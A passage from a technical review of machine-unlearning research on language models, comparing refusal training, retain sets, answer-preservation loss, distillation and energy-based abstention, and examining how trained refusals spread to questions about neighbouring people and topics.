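Chang and Lee chose 10 prominent people from several professions as targets, and GPT-4o wrote questions about them from Wikipedia. Profession neighbors are other people in the same profession as a target. Linked neighbors are people whose Wikipedia pages and the target's page link to each other. Chang and Lee kept only questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly before unlearning. The final sets contain 150 forget questions, 150 about profession neighbors, 182 about linked neighbors and 212 with the same sentence pattern as the forget questions.

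To compare patterns, they had GPT-4o replace names, dates and titles with a placeholder, then measured how similar the masked questions were:

$$\text{similarity}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{\text{distance}(s_1', s_2')}{\max(\text{length}(s_1'), \text{length}(s_2'))}$$

Here $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ are the masked questions, and the distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Two questions count as having the same pattern if they score at least 0.75. The profession and linked questions all score 0.4 or less against the forget set, so their wording differs from it, although they cover the same subject area.

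The measure compares wording, not meaning. "When was {X} born?" and "Where was {X} born?" have a character-level similarity of 0.89, although they ask for different facts. "What is {X}'s date of birth?" asks for the same fact as the first question but scores at most 0.64 against it.

Chang and Lee built the same-pattern questions using only patterns that at least three forget questions share, and filled them with names that don't appear in the other sets. These questions therefore have the forms that refusal training repeats most often.

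### Which neighbors lose the most

Chang and Lee first ran four unlearning methods without any retain loss and tested the model on each neighbor set. Two of the methods, IDK fine-tuning and the DPO variant, train the model to refuse. The utility score is a plain average of ROUGE recall, answer probability, similarity to the model's earlier output and the entailment score. The table shows the share of utility the model lost. The forgetting score was 0.300 before unlearning, and a higher score means the model reveals less.

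| Method | Learning rate | Forgetting score | Linked entity | Same profession | Same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 0.734 | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.00003 | 0.745 | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| IDK fine-tuning | 0.000003 | 0.657 | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| IDK fine-tuning | 0.000004 | 0.722 | 77% | 78% | 81% |
| DPO variant | 0.000006 | 0.600 | 49% | 48% | 58% |
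| DPO variant | 0.000007 | 0.622 | 55% | 52% | 70% |
| DPO variant | 0.000008 | 0.721 | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Utility fell most on same-pattern questions in every row. With IDK fine-tuning, however, the gap was only 3 to 5 points, and utility fell by more than 70% on every kind of neighbor. The DPO rows are more informative because they include milder training. At the two lower learning rates, utility fell 9 to 18 points more on same-pattern questions than on the others. At the highest rate, the gap narrowed to 6 points for linked questions and 12 for profession questions, and utility fell by at least 70% on all three sets. This fits refusal spreading first to questions of the same form and later to others.

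The utility score also compresses differences because a model that refuses everything still gets credit for answer probability, which keeps its score above zero. In Yuan and colleagues' run with 20 real people, the model refused almost every neighbor question and still averaged 0.10 on the same four measures. Chang and Lee's IDK model scored between 0.17 and 0.20 on the three neighbor sets, down from between 0.71 and 0.77, so its score had little room to fall further.

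The IDK model in the table's third row may not have distinguished the forgotten people at all. If the forgetting score is one minus the same average, the model scored 0.34 on the forget questions, higher than on any neighbor set. Some of the gap could come from answer probability, which refusals hardly affect, but a model that refused selectively would score lower on the forget questions than on the neighbor sets.

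When GPT-4o reworded the questions, the effect of the pattern nearly disappeared for refusal training. IDK fine-tuning lowered scores by 78% on reworded questions with the same pattern and by 76% on reworded questions with a different pattern. For gradient ascent, the drops were 56% and 49%. Chang and Lee conclude that the effect reaches beyond surface wording, but for refusals, a two-point gap is weak evidence when scores are already near their minimum.

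They also filled the forget set's patterns with companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. After IDK fine-tuning, the model lost 86% to 91% of its utility on these questions, compared with 77% on questions about people. If resemblance between subjects drove the spread, the loss should have been largest for people. However, the scores for this test seem to contain copying errors. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization have identical scores in all four non-human categories, and the DPO variant's score on people equals its forgetting score.

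The TOFU results are even harder to interpret. Chang and Lee write that scores fell more on same-pattern questions there too, but their reported scores show the opposite. IDK fine-tuning lowered scores by 64% on same-pattern questions and 71% on other questions about retained authors, and the DPO variant lowered them by 42% and 55%. Either the column labels or the text must be wrong. Each set has only 34 questions, so the TOFU result is weak evidence either way.

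They tried to explain the effect by using gradient ascent to suppress the answers to a group of similarly worded questions, and measured the gradients on other questions during training. The gradients grew faster on questions worded like the suppressed ones. This result may not apply to refusals, because gradient ascent suppresses a different answer for each question, whereas refusal training promotes the same few responses for all of them.

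### Which neighbors protect best

Chang and Lee then used each neighbor set in turn as the retain set. On average, training on same-pattern questions preserved same-pattern utility better than training on the other sets, by 14.7 points with the ordinary loss on correct answers and by 7.35 points with KL divergence. It also preserved utility on linked and profession neighbors about as well as the other sets did. But those averages combine all four methods, two of which don't train refusal. The next table gives the utility scores for refusal training alone, with the ordinary loss as the retain loss.

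| Method | Retain set used in training | Linked entity | Same profession | Same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.770 |
| IDK fine-tuning | None | 0.199 | 0.190 | 0.174 |
| IDK fine-tuning | Same profession | 0.166 | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| IDK fine-tuning | Linked entity | 0.201 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| IDK fine-tuning | Same pattern | 0.198 | 0.225 | 0.257 |
| DPO variant | None | 0.171 | 0.218 | 0.135 |
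| DPO variant | Same profession | 0.389 | 0.394 | 0.373 |
| DPO variant | Linked entity | 0.373 | 0.367 | 0.407 |
| DPO variant | Same pattern | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.474 |

With IDK fine-tuning, only the same-pattern set raised utility noticeably, and the model still kept just a third of its original score on same-pattern questions. Training on profession neighbors lowered the score even on those neighbors. With the DPO variant, all three sets made a large difference, and the same-pattern set was best on two of the three tests. Using KL divergence as the retain loss barely helped, and neither refusal method scored above 0.24 on any test with it, whichever set it trained on.

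Chang and Lee seem to have used the same questions for training and testing, so the same-pattern set's advantage on its own questions may partly come from having trained on them. That can't explain its gain on profession neighbors under IDK fine-tuning, from 0.190 to 0.225, but this gain is small and comes from a single run. The ranking agrees with the removal tests on JensUn++ described earlier, where dropping questions with the same sentence form reduced retained accuracy more than dropping the other kinds.

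### Linked people and general instructions

An older experiment mixed close neighbors with unrelated data. In *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 20 famous people to forget and 144 neighbors to keep. Each neighbor's Wikipedia page and the target's page link to each other, and the neighbors are among the most viewed of those linked pages. The researchers used GPT-4o to turn the pages into 15,651 questions to forget and 90,954 to retain. They also added 50,000 unrelated training examples from Alpaca-GPT4, a version of the Alpaca data with responses by GPT-4.

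Each experiment removed one person, and the results are averages over five people. "Retain quality" is the harmonic mean of answer probability, ROUGE recall and the truth-ratio score, each measured on neighbor questions and on general instructions. All figures are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and out of 100.

| Method | Forget quality | Retain quality | Average of eight general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
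| Before unlearning | 45.5 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| IDK fine-tuning, no retained data | 84.3 | 3.5 | 56.0 |
| IDK fine-tuning, with retained data | 71.9 | 46.1 | 62.8 |
| DPO variant, no retained data | 76.3 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| DPO variant, with retained data | 84.9 | 44.9 | 61.1 |

When Choi and colleagues trained without retained data, refusals about a single person brought retain quality close to zero. In RWKU, full fine-tuning on refusals about one person lowered the score on neighbor questions by only about half. Choi and colleagues used far more forget questions about each person, about 780 on average, so the amount of refusal training may matter as well as the number of people. With retained data, IDK fine-tuning lowered retain quality by about a tenth, a much better result than Yuan and colleagues got with the ordinary retain loss on 20 people.

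The test questions were new, but they came from the same pool of neighbors as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection extends to people left out of training. On Phi-3.5-Mini, retain quality rose from 34.9 before unlearning to 48.4 after IDK fine-tuning with retained data. The retained data must have improved the model's answers or their wording, and that improvement could hide some refusals.

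To test the neighbors' contribution, Choi and colleagues also trained with general instructions alone. Forgetting and general benchmark scores were comparable without the neighbors, but retain quality was much worse. They suggest that close examples help the model distinguish what to forget from what to keep. Only two of the five methods averaged in this comparison, IDK fine-tuning and the DPO variant, train refusals, so the size of the benefit for refusal training is unknown.

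A model may not connect people the same way Wikipedia links do. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds the neighbors from the model's own recall. Its method, MAGE, asks the model about a person ten times and keeps the names and works that appear in at least a fifth of the answers. It then repeats the process for those names and works. One neighbor it finds for Taylor Swift is Ed Sheeran.

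Li and colleagues compared MAGE's neighbors with general Wikipedia data as the retain set, using gradient ascent to unlearn. With the ordinary retain loss, ROUGE recall on neighbor questions was 0.584 with MAGE's neighbors and 0.564 with the Wikipedia data. With KL divergence, the scores were 0.616 and 0.603. The model had scored 0.690 before unlearning. The advantage of MAGE's neighbors is small, and because both comparisons used gradient ascent, they provide little evidence about refusals.

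MAGE's questions would also pose an unusual problem for refusal training because the person is the answer, as in "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" The model would have to refuse that question but answer a similar one about Sheeran. Neither question would name the artist, so the model could only tell them apart by working out the answers first.

### A retain set that shrinks with each request

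Yuan and colleagues tested unlearning with a shrinking set of retained examples. They made nine successive requests, each to remove 20 of TOFU's invented authors. The retain set for each request contained only the authors not yet requested for removal, so it shrank from 3,600 questions in the first request to 400 in the ninth. They used IDK fine-tuning with their answer preservation loss, which also penalises refusals on retained questions.

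Overall utility fell over the last few requests and was almost zero after the ninth. The losses were on real authors and world facts, which training never covered, while ROUGE and entailment scores on the retained authors stayed stable throughout. A small retain set protected its own questions but not more distant knowledge.

Yuan and colleagues suspect that the answer preservation loss stopped working because the retained examples had become too easy. The loss's gradient shrinks as the right answer becomes much more probable than a refusal. When training repeats the same few hundred questions, the model may become so sure of their answers that the loss hardly affects the weights. Refusals could then become more likely on questions outside the retain set, with little to prevent it.

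They repeated the run with random Alpaca examples added to the retain set, so that it always had at least 2,000 examples. By the ninth request, 1,600 of the 2,000 came from Alpaca. This largely repaired the drop in utility, although the Alpaca examples had nothing to do with authors. The result is also evidence that retain examples don't have to be closely matched to be useful, at least for protecting knowledge far from the forget set.

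The top-up probably changed the variety of the retained examples more than the number used per refusal. If the run followed TOFU's usual practice of drawing one retained example for each forget question, a pass during the ninth request had 400 retained examples and 400 forget questions, with or without Alpaca. Every pass would reuse the same 400 retained questions without Alpaca, while a pass with it would contain about 80 questions about retained authors and 320 unrelated instructions. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether the same top-up would help refusal training with an ordinary retain loss.

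When Yuan and colleagues removed two authors at a time in a long sequence, IDK fine-tuning with the ordinary loss was the only baseline whose utility never fell to nearly zero. The same method had collapsed when it had to remove ten authors at once. Each small request involves few refusals and little training, so splitting a large forget set into small batches might limit the spread, although the forgetting also has to last from one request to the next.

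### Forget questions the model could not answer

The forget set can also differ from what the model knows. People who ask for removal can list facts about themselves but can't see which ones the model has learned, so a request may omit facts the model knows or include facts it never learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this forget-set misalignment in *Confess What You Know*.

They created both situations with 20 TOFU authors. For each author, they taught Llama-2-7B-Chat the answers to ten questions and withheld others. One forget set contained five of the learned questions per author, and a second added five per author that the model had never seen. They then ran gradient ascent on each set for 60 steps.

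| Forget set | Answer probability, retained authors | ROUGE recall, retained authors | Answer probability, real authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.058 |
| Learned questions only | 0.658 | 0.640 | 0.063 |
| Learned and never-learned questions | 0.412 | 0.609 | 0.004 |

The never-learned questions did more damage to answer probability than to the answers the model actually wrote. The second forget set also had twice as many questions, so its content was not the only difference. Kim and colleagues separated the two groups' contributions by approximating the increase in the retain loss after one step:

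$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta\,\frac{n_L}{n_L+n_N}\; g_L \cdot g_{\text{retain}} + \eta\,\frac{n_N}{n_L+n_N}\; g_N \cdot g_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $n_L$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of learned and never-learned questions, and each $g$ is the gradient of the loss on that group's answers. The second product was much larger than the first during training. Kim and colleagues explain that an update meant to erase an answer the model never learned has nothing specific to erase, so it disturbs more general abilities.

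This argument is about gradient ascent and doesn't transfer directly to IDK fine-tuning, whose loss never contains the answer to a forget question. It applies more to the DPO variant, whose loss does contain the answer. In IDK fine-tuning, questions about facts the model never learned could increase the spread by adding more refusals in the same form as the other examples. Or they could lead the model to associate refusing with uncertainty, which would be mostly harmless but wouldn't help it refuse questions about facts it does know.

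In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about 20 authors, using four ways of building the forget set. One set was TOFU's own questions. The model generated the other three by recalling questions and answers freely, by following RWKU's procedure, or through Kim and colleagues' own method, CONFS. CONFS prompts the model for what it knows about a person, breaks the answers into single facts, prompts it with follow-up questions and drops facts that it doesn't repeat consistently. The table shows ROUGE recall after refusal training.

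| Forget set | Requested facts not in TOFU's forget set | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.943 | 0.875 |
| TOFU's own questions | 0% | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| RWKU procedure | 68% | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Free recall | 91% | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.017 |

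The refusal spread almost everywhere in all four runs. Even training on TOFU's own questions, which match the model's knowledge exactly, left almost no correct answers about retained authors, real authors or the world. A well-matched forget set is therefore not enough to contain the refusal. With refusal training, the scores for the model-built sets are near zero and differ by only a few hundredths, which is too little to rank them, although Kim and colleagues say CONFS preserves utility better than the others. Answer probability on retained authors stayed between 0.68 and 0.78, a sign that the model still has much of the knowledge.

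The experiment could hardly have found an effect of mismatched questions, because the refusal training had no retain loss and all the models had already collapsed, leaving no performance for never-learned questions to damage. The closest thing to an exception was a model that takes images as well as text. Its ROUGE recall on real-world questions fell from 0.52 before unlearning to 0.12 after refusal training with CONFS, and to below 0.03 with the other forget sets. The CONFS score varied considerably between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

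Li and colleagues tested a related problem, forget sets that contain wrong facts. They mixed correct and incorrect questions and answers in proportions from 0% to 100% and ran gradient ascent on each mixture. The results barely changed with the proportion. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding, because Li and colleagues took their wrong facts from the model's own recall, so the model associated those facts with the person. The never-learned facts in Kim and colleagues' controlled test came from outside the model.

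### Proportion, closeness and breadth

Of these properties, closeness has the most direct support in refusal experiments. The damage appears first on questions that copy the forget set's wording, and training on such questions protects them better than training on questions about people with the same profession or a personal link. For IDK fine-tuning, though, the gain was too small to prevent a collapse. Breadth matters for knowledge far from the forget set, as the Alpaca top-up showed. The best result for plain IDK fine-tuning came from Choi and colleagues, who combined close neighbors with general instructions, but they also removed only one person at a time, which makes the task easier.

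The evidence on proportion is much weaker, partly because "more retained examples" can mean two things. Suppose a training batch contains $n_F$ forget examples with average loss $L_F$ and $n_R$ retained examples with average loss $L_R$. If the training code averages over the whole batch, the loss is

$$L = \frac{n_F L_F + n_R L_R}{n_F + n_R}$$

If the code averages the loss over all examples together, two retained examples for each forget example give the retain loss twice the weight of the refusal loss. If it instead averages each group separately and adds the results, as in the formula by Maini and colleagues, the two losses have equal weight regardless of group size, and extra retained examples only add variety.

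None of these studies varies only the ratio of forget to retained questions, so they don't show whether a different ratio would have changed the outcome. Yuan and colleagues used equal numbers of forget and retained questions for 20 real people, and the model collapsed. Choi and colleagues sampled at random from a retained set several times larger than the forget set, and the model mostly kept its answers. The two studies also differed in the number of people, the kinds of neighbor and the questions.

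The missing experiment would fine-tune a model to say "I don't know" while keeping the forget set and the number of refusal examples fixed. It would increase the number of retained examples per refusal in steps, once using same-pattern neighbors, once using general instructions and once using a mixture. It would then count refusals on unseen questions about people left out of the fine-tuning data.

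## Experiments that penalise refusal on retained questions

The ordinary retain loss trains the model only on right answers, however well the retained examples are chosen. Yuan and colleagues instead use an answer preservation loss, which pairs the right answer to each retained question with a randomly chosen refusal template and trains the model to prefer the right answer.

### The answer preservation loss

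For a retained question $x$ with right answer $y$ and refusal template $y'$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{p(y'|x)}{p(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ and $\beta$ serve the same purposes as in direct preference optimization (DPO). The loss falls when the answer becomes more likely relative to the refusal. It resembles DPO with the roles reversed, so that the right answer is the preferred response and the refusal is the rejected one. It doesn't compare the model with its original version, so the trainer need not keep a copy. Yuan and colleagues use this loss in place of the ordinary retain loss, adding it with equal weight to the usual refusal loss on the forget set.

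Its gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{AP}} = \mathbb{E}\left[W\left(\nabla \log p(y'|x) - \nabla \log p(y|x)\right)\right], \qquad W = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y'|x)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the first term makes the refusal less likely and the second makes the answer more likely. $W$ sets the strength of both and depends on the odds, which are the answer's probability divided by the refusal's. The table compares a $\beta$ of 0.1, which Yuan and colleagues used, with a $\beta$ of 1.

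| Odds of the answer over the refusal | $W$ with $\beta = 0.1$ | $W$ with $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{50}$ | 0.007 | almost 0 |
| $e^{30}$ | 0.05 | almost 0 |
| $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) | 0.27 | 0.00005 |
| 1 (equally likely) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $e^{-10}$ (refusal far more likely) | 0.73 | almost 1 |

The correction starts small and grows as the refusal becomes more likely. With a $\beta$ of 1, it would stay negligible until the model was close to refusing. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, when the answer is still 22,000 times as likely as the refusal, the correction already has more than half the strength it has when the two are equally likely.

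This loss also differs from the ordinary one at the first token, where the model chooses between answering and refusing. Suppose the answer and the refusal begin with different tokens, and the refusal's first token has probability $p_r$. Raising that token's score raises $\log p(y'|x)$ at the rate $1 - p_r$ and lowers $\log p(y|x)$ at the rate $p_r$. The loss's gradient with respect to that score is therefore $W(1 - p_r + p_r) = W$.

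Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the same score is only $p_r$, or less if the code averages over the answer's tokens. If the model is nearly certain of its answer, and nearly certain to finish a refusal once it starts one, odds of $e^{10}$ in favour of the answer mean that $p_r$ is about 0.00005. Answer preservation then pushes the refusal down about 6,000 times as hard as cross-entropy does. In the earlier example of a five-token refusal, the initial push towards refusing a forget question was about 0.2. $W$ reaches 0.2 when the answer is about a million times as likely as the refusal, so answer preservation can match that push long before the model starts refusing retained questions.

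### Results on invented authors

The table compares the two retain losses on TOFU. Both models trained on the same refusals for five passes at the same learning rate. The first three score columns show ROUGE recall.

| Authors removed | Retain loss | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts | Retained answers that pass the entailment check | Forget efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 52% | 0.770 |
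| 2 | Answer preservation | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 92% | 0.763 |
| 10 | Ordinary | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.3% | 0.795 |
| 10 | Answer preservation | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 65% | 0.748 |
| 20 | Ordinary | 0.14 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 14% | 0.760 |
| 20 | Answer preservation | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 63% | 0.743 |

With 10 authors removed, the model with the ordinary retain loss refused nearly everything, while the one with answer preservation still answered most questions in all three test sets. One retained question asks for the name of a romance author from Kingston, Jamaica. With 20 authors removed, the first model replied "That's a mystery to me as well," while the second gave the reference answer word for word.

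The protection also extended to real authors and world facts, which the loss never trained on. Model utility stayed stable throughout training instead of collapsing and partly recovering. This fits the explanation that the collapse happens because the ordinary loss counteracts it too late.

Some damage remains. Retained ROUGE fell from 0.88 with two authors removed to 0.76 with ten, and the entailment score fell further. Most of this loss probably doesn't come from refusals. With ten authors removed, the average similarity between the model's new and earlier output was 0.90, while a model that refused nearly everything scored about 0.05. The model can therefore have refused at most about 11% of the retained questions, even if all its other outputs were unchanged. The rest of the loss must come from changed wording or wrong answers.

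The new loss weakened forgetting only slightly. With ten authors removed, forget efficacy fell from 0.795 to 0.748, and about 70% of that drop came from answer probability and the truth ratio, which a refusal hardly affects. The model revealed the reference answer to 2 of the 200 forget questions, compared with none under the ordinary loss. With 20 authors removed, it revealed 5 of the 300 that Yuan and colleagues sampled. The probability of the forgotten answers rose from 0.60 to 0.71 in the ten-author run, so the new loss left slightly more of the forgotten knowledge in the model despite its refusals.

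### Results on real people

The real-person experiment removed knowledge of 20 people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the model on 20 others whom training never mentioned. The last two rows come from separate runs with low-rank adapters.

| Measure | Before | Ordinary retain loss | Answer preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE recall, neighbors | 0.780 | 0.0015 | 0.708 |
| Neighbor answers that pass the entailment check | 63% | 0% | 44% |
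| ROUGE recall, forgotten people | 0.806 | 0.0018 | 0.038 |
| TriviaQA | 0.511 | 0.248 | 0.336 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.361 | 0.324 | 0.271 |
| Average of five general tests | 0.566 | 0.493 | 0.499 |
| Model utility on neighbors, low-rank adapters | 0.615 | 0 | 0.535 |
| TriviaQA, low-rank adapters | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.471 |

Answer preservation restored nearly all of the lost ROUGE score on neighbour questions but recovered only about a third of the drop on TriviaQA. The penalty applies only to questions in the retain set, here 400 questions about 20 other people. The neighbour test questions came from the same collection as the retain set, whereas TriviaQA covers general trivia.

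It is less clear why the protection reached world facts in TOFU but only part of TriviaQA. Question difficulty may explain some of the difference. The model answered only about half the TriviaQA questions correctly before unlearning, so it was probably unsure of many answers, and a small push is enough to turn a low-probability answer into a refusal. Making the model refuse world-fact questions, such as where to find the Eiffel Tower, takes a much larger push. The model may also have forgotten some of the TriviaQA answers.

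The TruthfulQA score fell further with answer preservation than with the ordinary retain loss, to the lowest of any refusal method in the comparison. TruthfulQA is multiple-choice, so refusals can't have caused the drop directly. The drop also lowered the five-test average, which is almost the same for the two retain losses.

With low-rank adapters, the model kept most of its utility on neighbors and lost only 4 points on TriviaQA. Training on the retained questions alone had already lowered the TriviaQA score by about 3 points, so the refusal training accounted for only about 1 point of the drop. Forget efficacy was 0.82, the same as with full fine-tuning.

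### Adapters and preference optimization

The adapter runs on TOFU are a stricter test of the loss, because Yuan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method. With ten authors removed, answer preservation gave a utility of 0.75 and an efficacy of 0.74, against 0.75 and 0.26 for the ordinary loss. With 20 authors removed, the scores were 0.76 and 0.74, against 0.43 and 0.71. With answer preservation, at least one learning rate therefore let the model refuse questions about the forgotten authors while answering those about the others.

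Combining answer preservation with the DPO variant gave a worse trade-off. Utility stayed high, at 0.72 with 10 authors removed and 0.70 with 20, compared with zero under the ordinary retain loss. But efficacy dropped from 0.82 to 0.55 with 10 and from 0.80 to 0.54 with 20, too low for the model to have refused every forget question.

A likely reason is that DPO's push towards refusal weakens during training. Its gradient weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely, relative to the true answer, than it was in the original model. If the true answer started out $e^{50}$ times as likely as the refusal and DPO also used a $\beta$ of 0.1, the weight would be down to 0.007 by the time the two were equally likely. On similar retained questions, the weight for answer preservation instead rises towards 0.5 as the refusal's probability approaches the true answer's. IDK fine-tuning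 keeps pushing at nearly full strength until the refusal is likely, which may be why it still learned to refuse under the same penalty.

### Distilling from a teacher that answers nearby questions

Answer preservation needs a list of refusals to penalise. Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, instead take the target behaviour from a second model. The teacher is a frozen model that receives an instruction with each question, for example to refuse questions about Harry Potter or to answer questions about related subjects. The student, which is the model in training, sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's scores for the next token:

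$$L = \sum_{i \in \text{teacher's top } K} d\left(g_\theta^i, g_{\text{ref}}^i\right) + \alpha \sum_{j \in \text{student's top } K} d\left(g_\theta^j, g_{\text{ref}}^j\right)$$

Here $g_\theta^i$ and $g_{\text{ref}}^i$ are the student's and teacher's scores for token $i$, $\alpha$ is the weight of the second sum, and $d$ is a distance that is quadratic for small gaps and linear for large ones. The first sum trains the student to favour the tokens the teacher favours. The second covers the tokens the student favours, even if the teacher ranks them low.

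Zhong and colleagues introduced the second sum to suppress forgotten answers, but it should also suppress unwanted refusals. If the student starts to score "I" highly as the first token of its answer to a neighbor question, "I" enters the student's top $K$, and the loss pulls that score down to the teacher's value.

They also converted all the training data to questions and answers and had a language model write questions about nearby subjects. Boundary examples pair a restricted concept with a legitimate neighbor, such as making cyberweapons with general computer security principles. Before the conversion, the gradients of the training objectives were almost at right angles (cosine similarities of 0.04 to 0.08), and afterwards they were strongly aligned. A shared format seems to help when the neighbor questions have proper answers, but it helps refusals spread when they don't.

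Zhong and colleagues measured over-refusal with multiple-choice questions about neighbouring subjects. The options included the right answer, plausible wrong ones and refusals such as "I do not know". The table gives results for unlearning the Harry Potter books. The first two columns are ROUGE scores on open questions, and the others are accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Forgotten subject | General knowledge | Neighbor questions, multiple choice | MMLU |
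|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 32.1 | 84.3 | 57.3 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals and right answers | 0.3 | 49.6 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| Instructions only, all at once | 6.2 | 60.9 | 26.8 | 60.3 |
| Bidirectional distillation | 2.7 | 78.1 | 58.5 | 59.2 |
| Instructions only, the right one for each question | 2.1 | 80.1 | 58.5 | 60.7 |

Bidirectional distillation matched the correctly instructed model on neighbor questions. (The paper's text gives 58.9, but its table gives 58.5.) The model that received all the instructions at once did far worse, and a student that Zhong and colleagues distilled from it in one direction also scored 26.8. A student can therefore inherit over-abstention from its teacher, so the instructions matter as much as the loss.

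The second sum made little difference to neighbor accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues replaced their loss with the one-directional version, it fell by less than a point, to 57.6, and general ROUGE fell from 78.1 to 74.0. The data and the teacher's separate instructions probably contributed most to neighbor accuracy. The ablation changed only the loss, so it can't show how much the boundary examples contributed.

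Multiple-choice accuracy is also a weak test of refusal because it scores "I do not know" the same as a wrong answer, and the paper's main results don't give the share of each. Fine-tuning on refusals lowered accuracy on neighboring subjects by 11% relative to the original model, but it lowered general ROUGE on open questions by 41%. Open questions about the neighboring subjects might also have shown a larger loss.

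### Deciding on refusal after the model has answered

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, keep refusal sentences out of training altogether. They train the model to be unsure about the forget set and let a separate check issue the refusals. The check relies on "free energy", calculated from the scores $z_v$ of all possible next tokens:

$$E = -\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The energy is low when the model gives some token a high score, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that it has an answer ready. Their training method, EUA, combines the ordinary loss on retained answers with a penalty on the energy at each token:

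$$L_{\text{energy}} = \sum_{\text{forget}} \max(m_F - E,\, 0)^2 + \sum_{\text{retain}} \max(E - m_R,\, 0)^2$$

The penalty applies when the energy on a forgotten answer falls below the margin $m_F$ or the energy on a retained answer rises above $m_R$. Both margins come from the original model's token scores, where $m_R$ is the energy of the top half and $m_F$ is the energy of the bottom half. After the trained model writes a response, the system averages the five highest token energies in it. If the average exceeds a threshold halfway between the typical margins, the system replaces the response with a refusal template.

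Because training contains no refusals, it can't make "I'm not sure" more likely on similar questions. Over-abstention would instead come from the check, when a retained answer's energy crosses the threshold. Long answers are probably more likely to cross it, since adding tokens to a response can raise but never lower the average of its five highest energies. Yang and colleagues describe this average as independent of length, but only the number of tokens averaged is independent of length.

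They measured retained performance on TOFU with "retention quality", a score out of 10 that combines model utility with how easily the model reproduces retained answers. One of their baselines uses DPO to train refusals alongside a retain loss.

| Model | Authors removed | Before | DPO with refusals | EUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7.37 | 6.18 | 6.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20 | 7.37 | 6.38 | 6.69 |
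| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 7.46 | 3.42 | 7.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 7.46 | 6.83 | 7.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 7.48 | 4.68 | 7.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 7.48 | 5.67 | 7.42 |

The larger models lost almost nothing with EUA, while the smallest lost about 9%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the check recognised 100% of the forget questions, both before and after attacks that tried to persuade the model not to refuse. But a check that flagged every question would also score 100%, and the main results don't include the share of retained questions that it wrongly flags. Retention quality would reveal those errors only if the evaluators scored the output after the check had replaced it, and the definition of the score doesn't specify whether they did.

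Results on real text were less favourable. ROUGE on retained material fell from 67.0 to 50.5 after EUA removed book passages, and from 54.3 to 39.1 after it removed news articles. EUA's retention scores after unlearning were the best among the methods compared, but they were still about a quarter lower than before. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a retain loss, which may be hard to build in some settings, and that they have not yet tested it on large-scale pretraining data.

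### How much the baselines explain

Each of these methods beat baselines run by its own developers. On TOFU with full fine-tuning, Yuan and colleagues gave every method the same fixed settings. When unlearning facts about real people, they tuned each baseline but used one stated setting for answer preservation, which favours the baselines. But they never varied the weight of the ordinary retain loss relative to the refusal loss, and increasing that weight is the simplest alternative to adding a new loss.

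The DPO results from Yang and colleagues suggest that such tuning matters. They tried several forget-loss weights and several values of $\beta$, and their DPO models kept between 46% and 93% of their original retention quality. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the same kind of training reduced utility to zero. The two studies also used different models, training lengths and scores, so the weight may not be the main cause of the difference. In all six models that Yang and colleagues tested, DPO did more damage with 10 authors removed than with 20, as IDK fine-tuning did in the older runs.

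Neither 2026 study used answer preservation as a baseline. A direct comparison would run all three methods, and IDK fine-tuning at several retain-loss weights, on the same forget set, then count refusals on open questions outside the retain set.

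## Experiments that train the model to judge whether a question is in scope

IDK fine-tuning pairs a question with a refusal, but the pair doesn't show why the model should refuse that question and not others. Answer preservation and distillation limit the damage by protecting the model's answers to retained questions. The methods in this section aim to teach the model which questions the removal request covers. One rewards the model both for refusing those questions and for answering the rest. Others train it to reason about the question before it refuses, or to imitate a copy of itself that has instructions to abstain. All of them move away from a single fixed refusal sentence, which a model can learn to attach to any question with a similar form.

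### A reward for refusing and for answering

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

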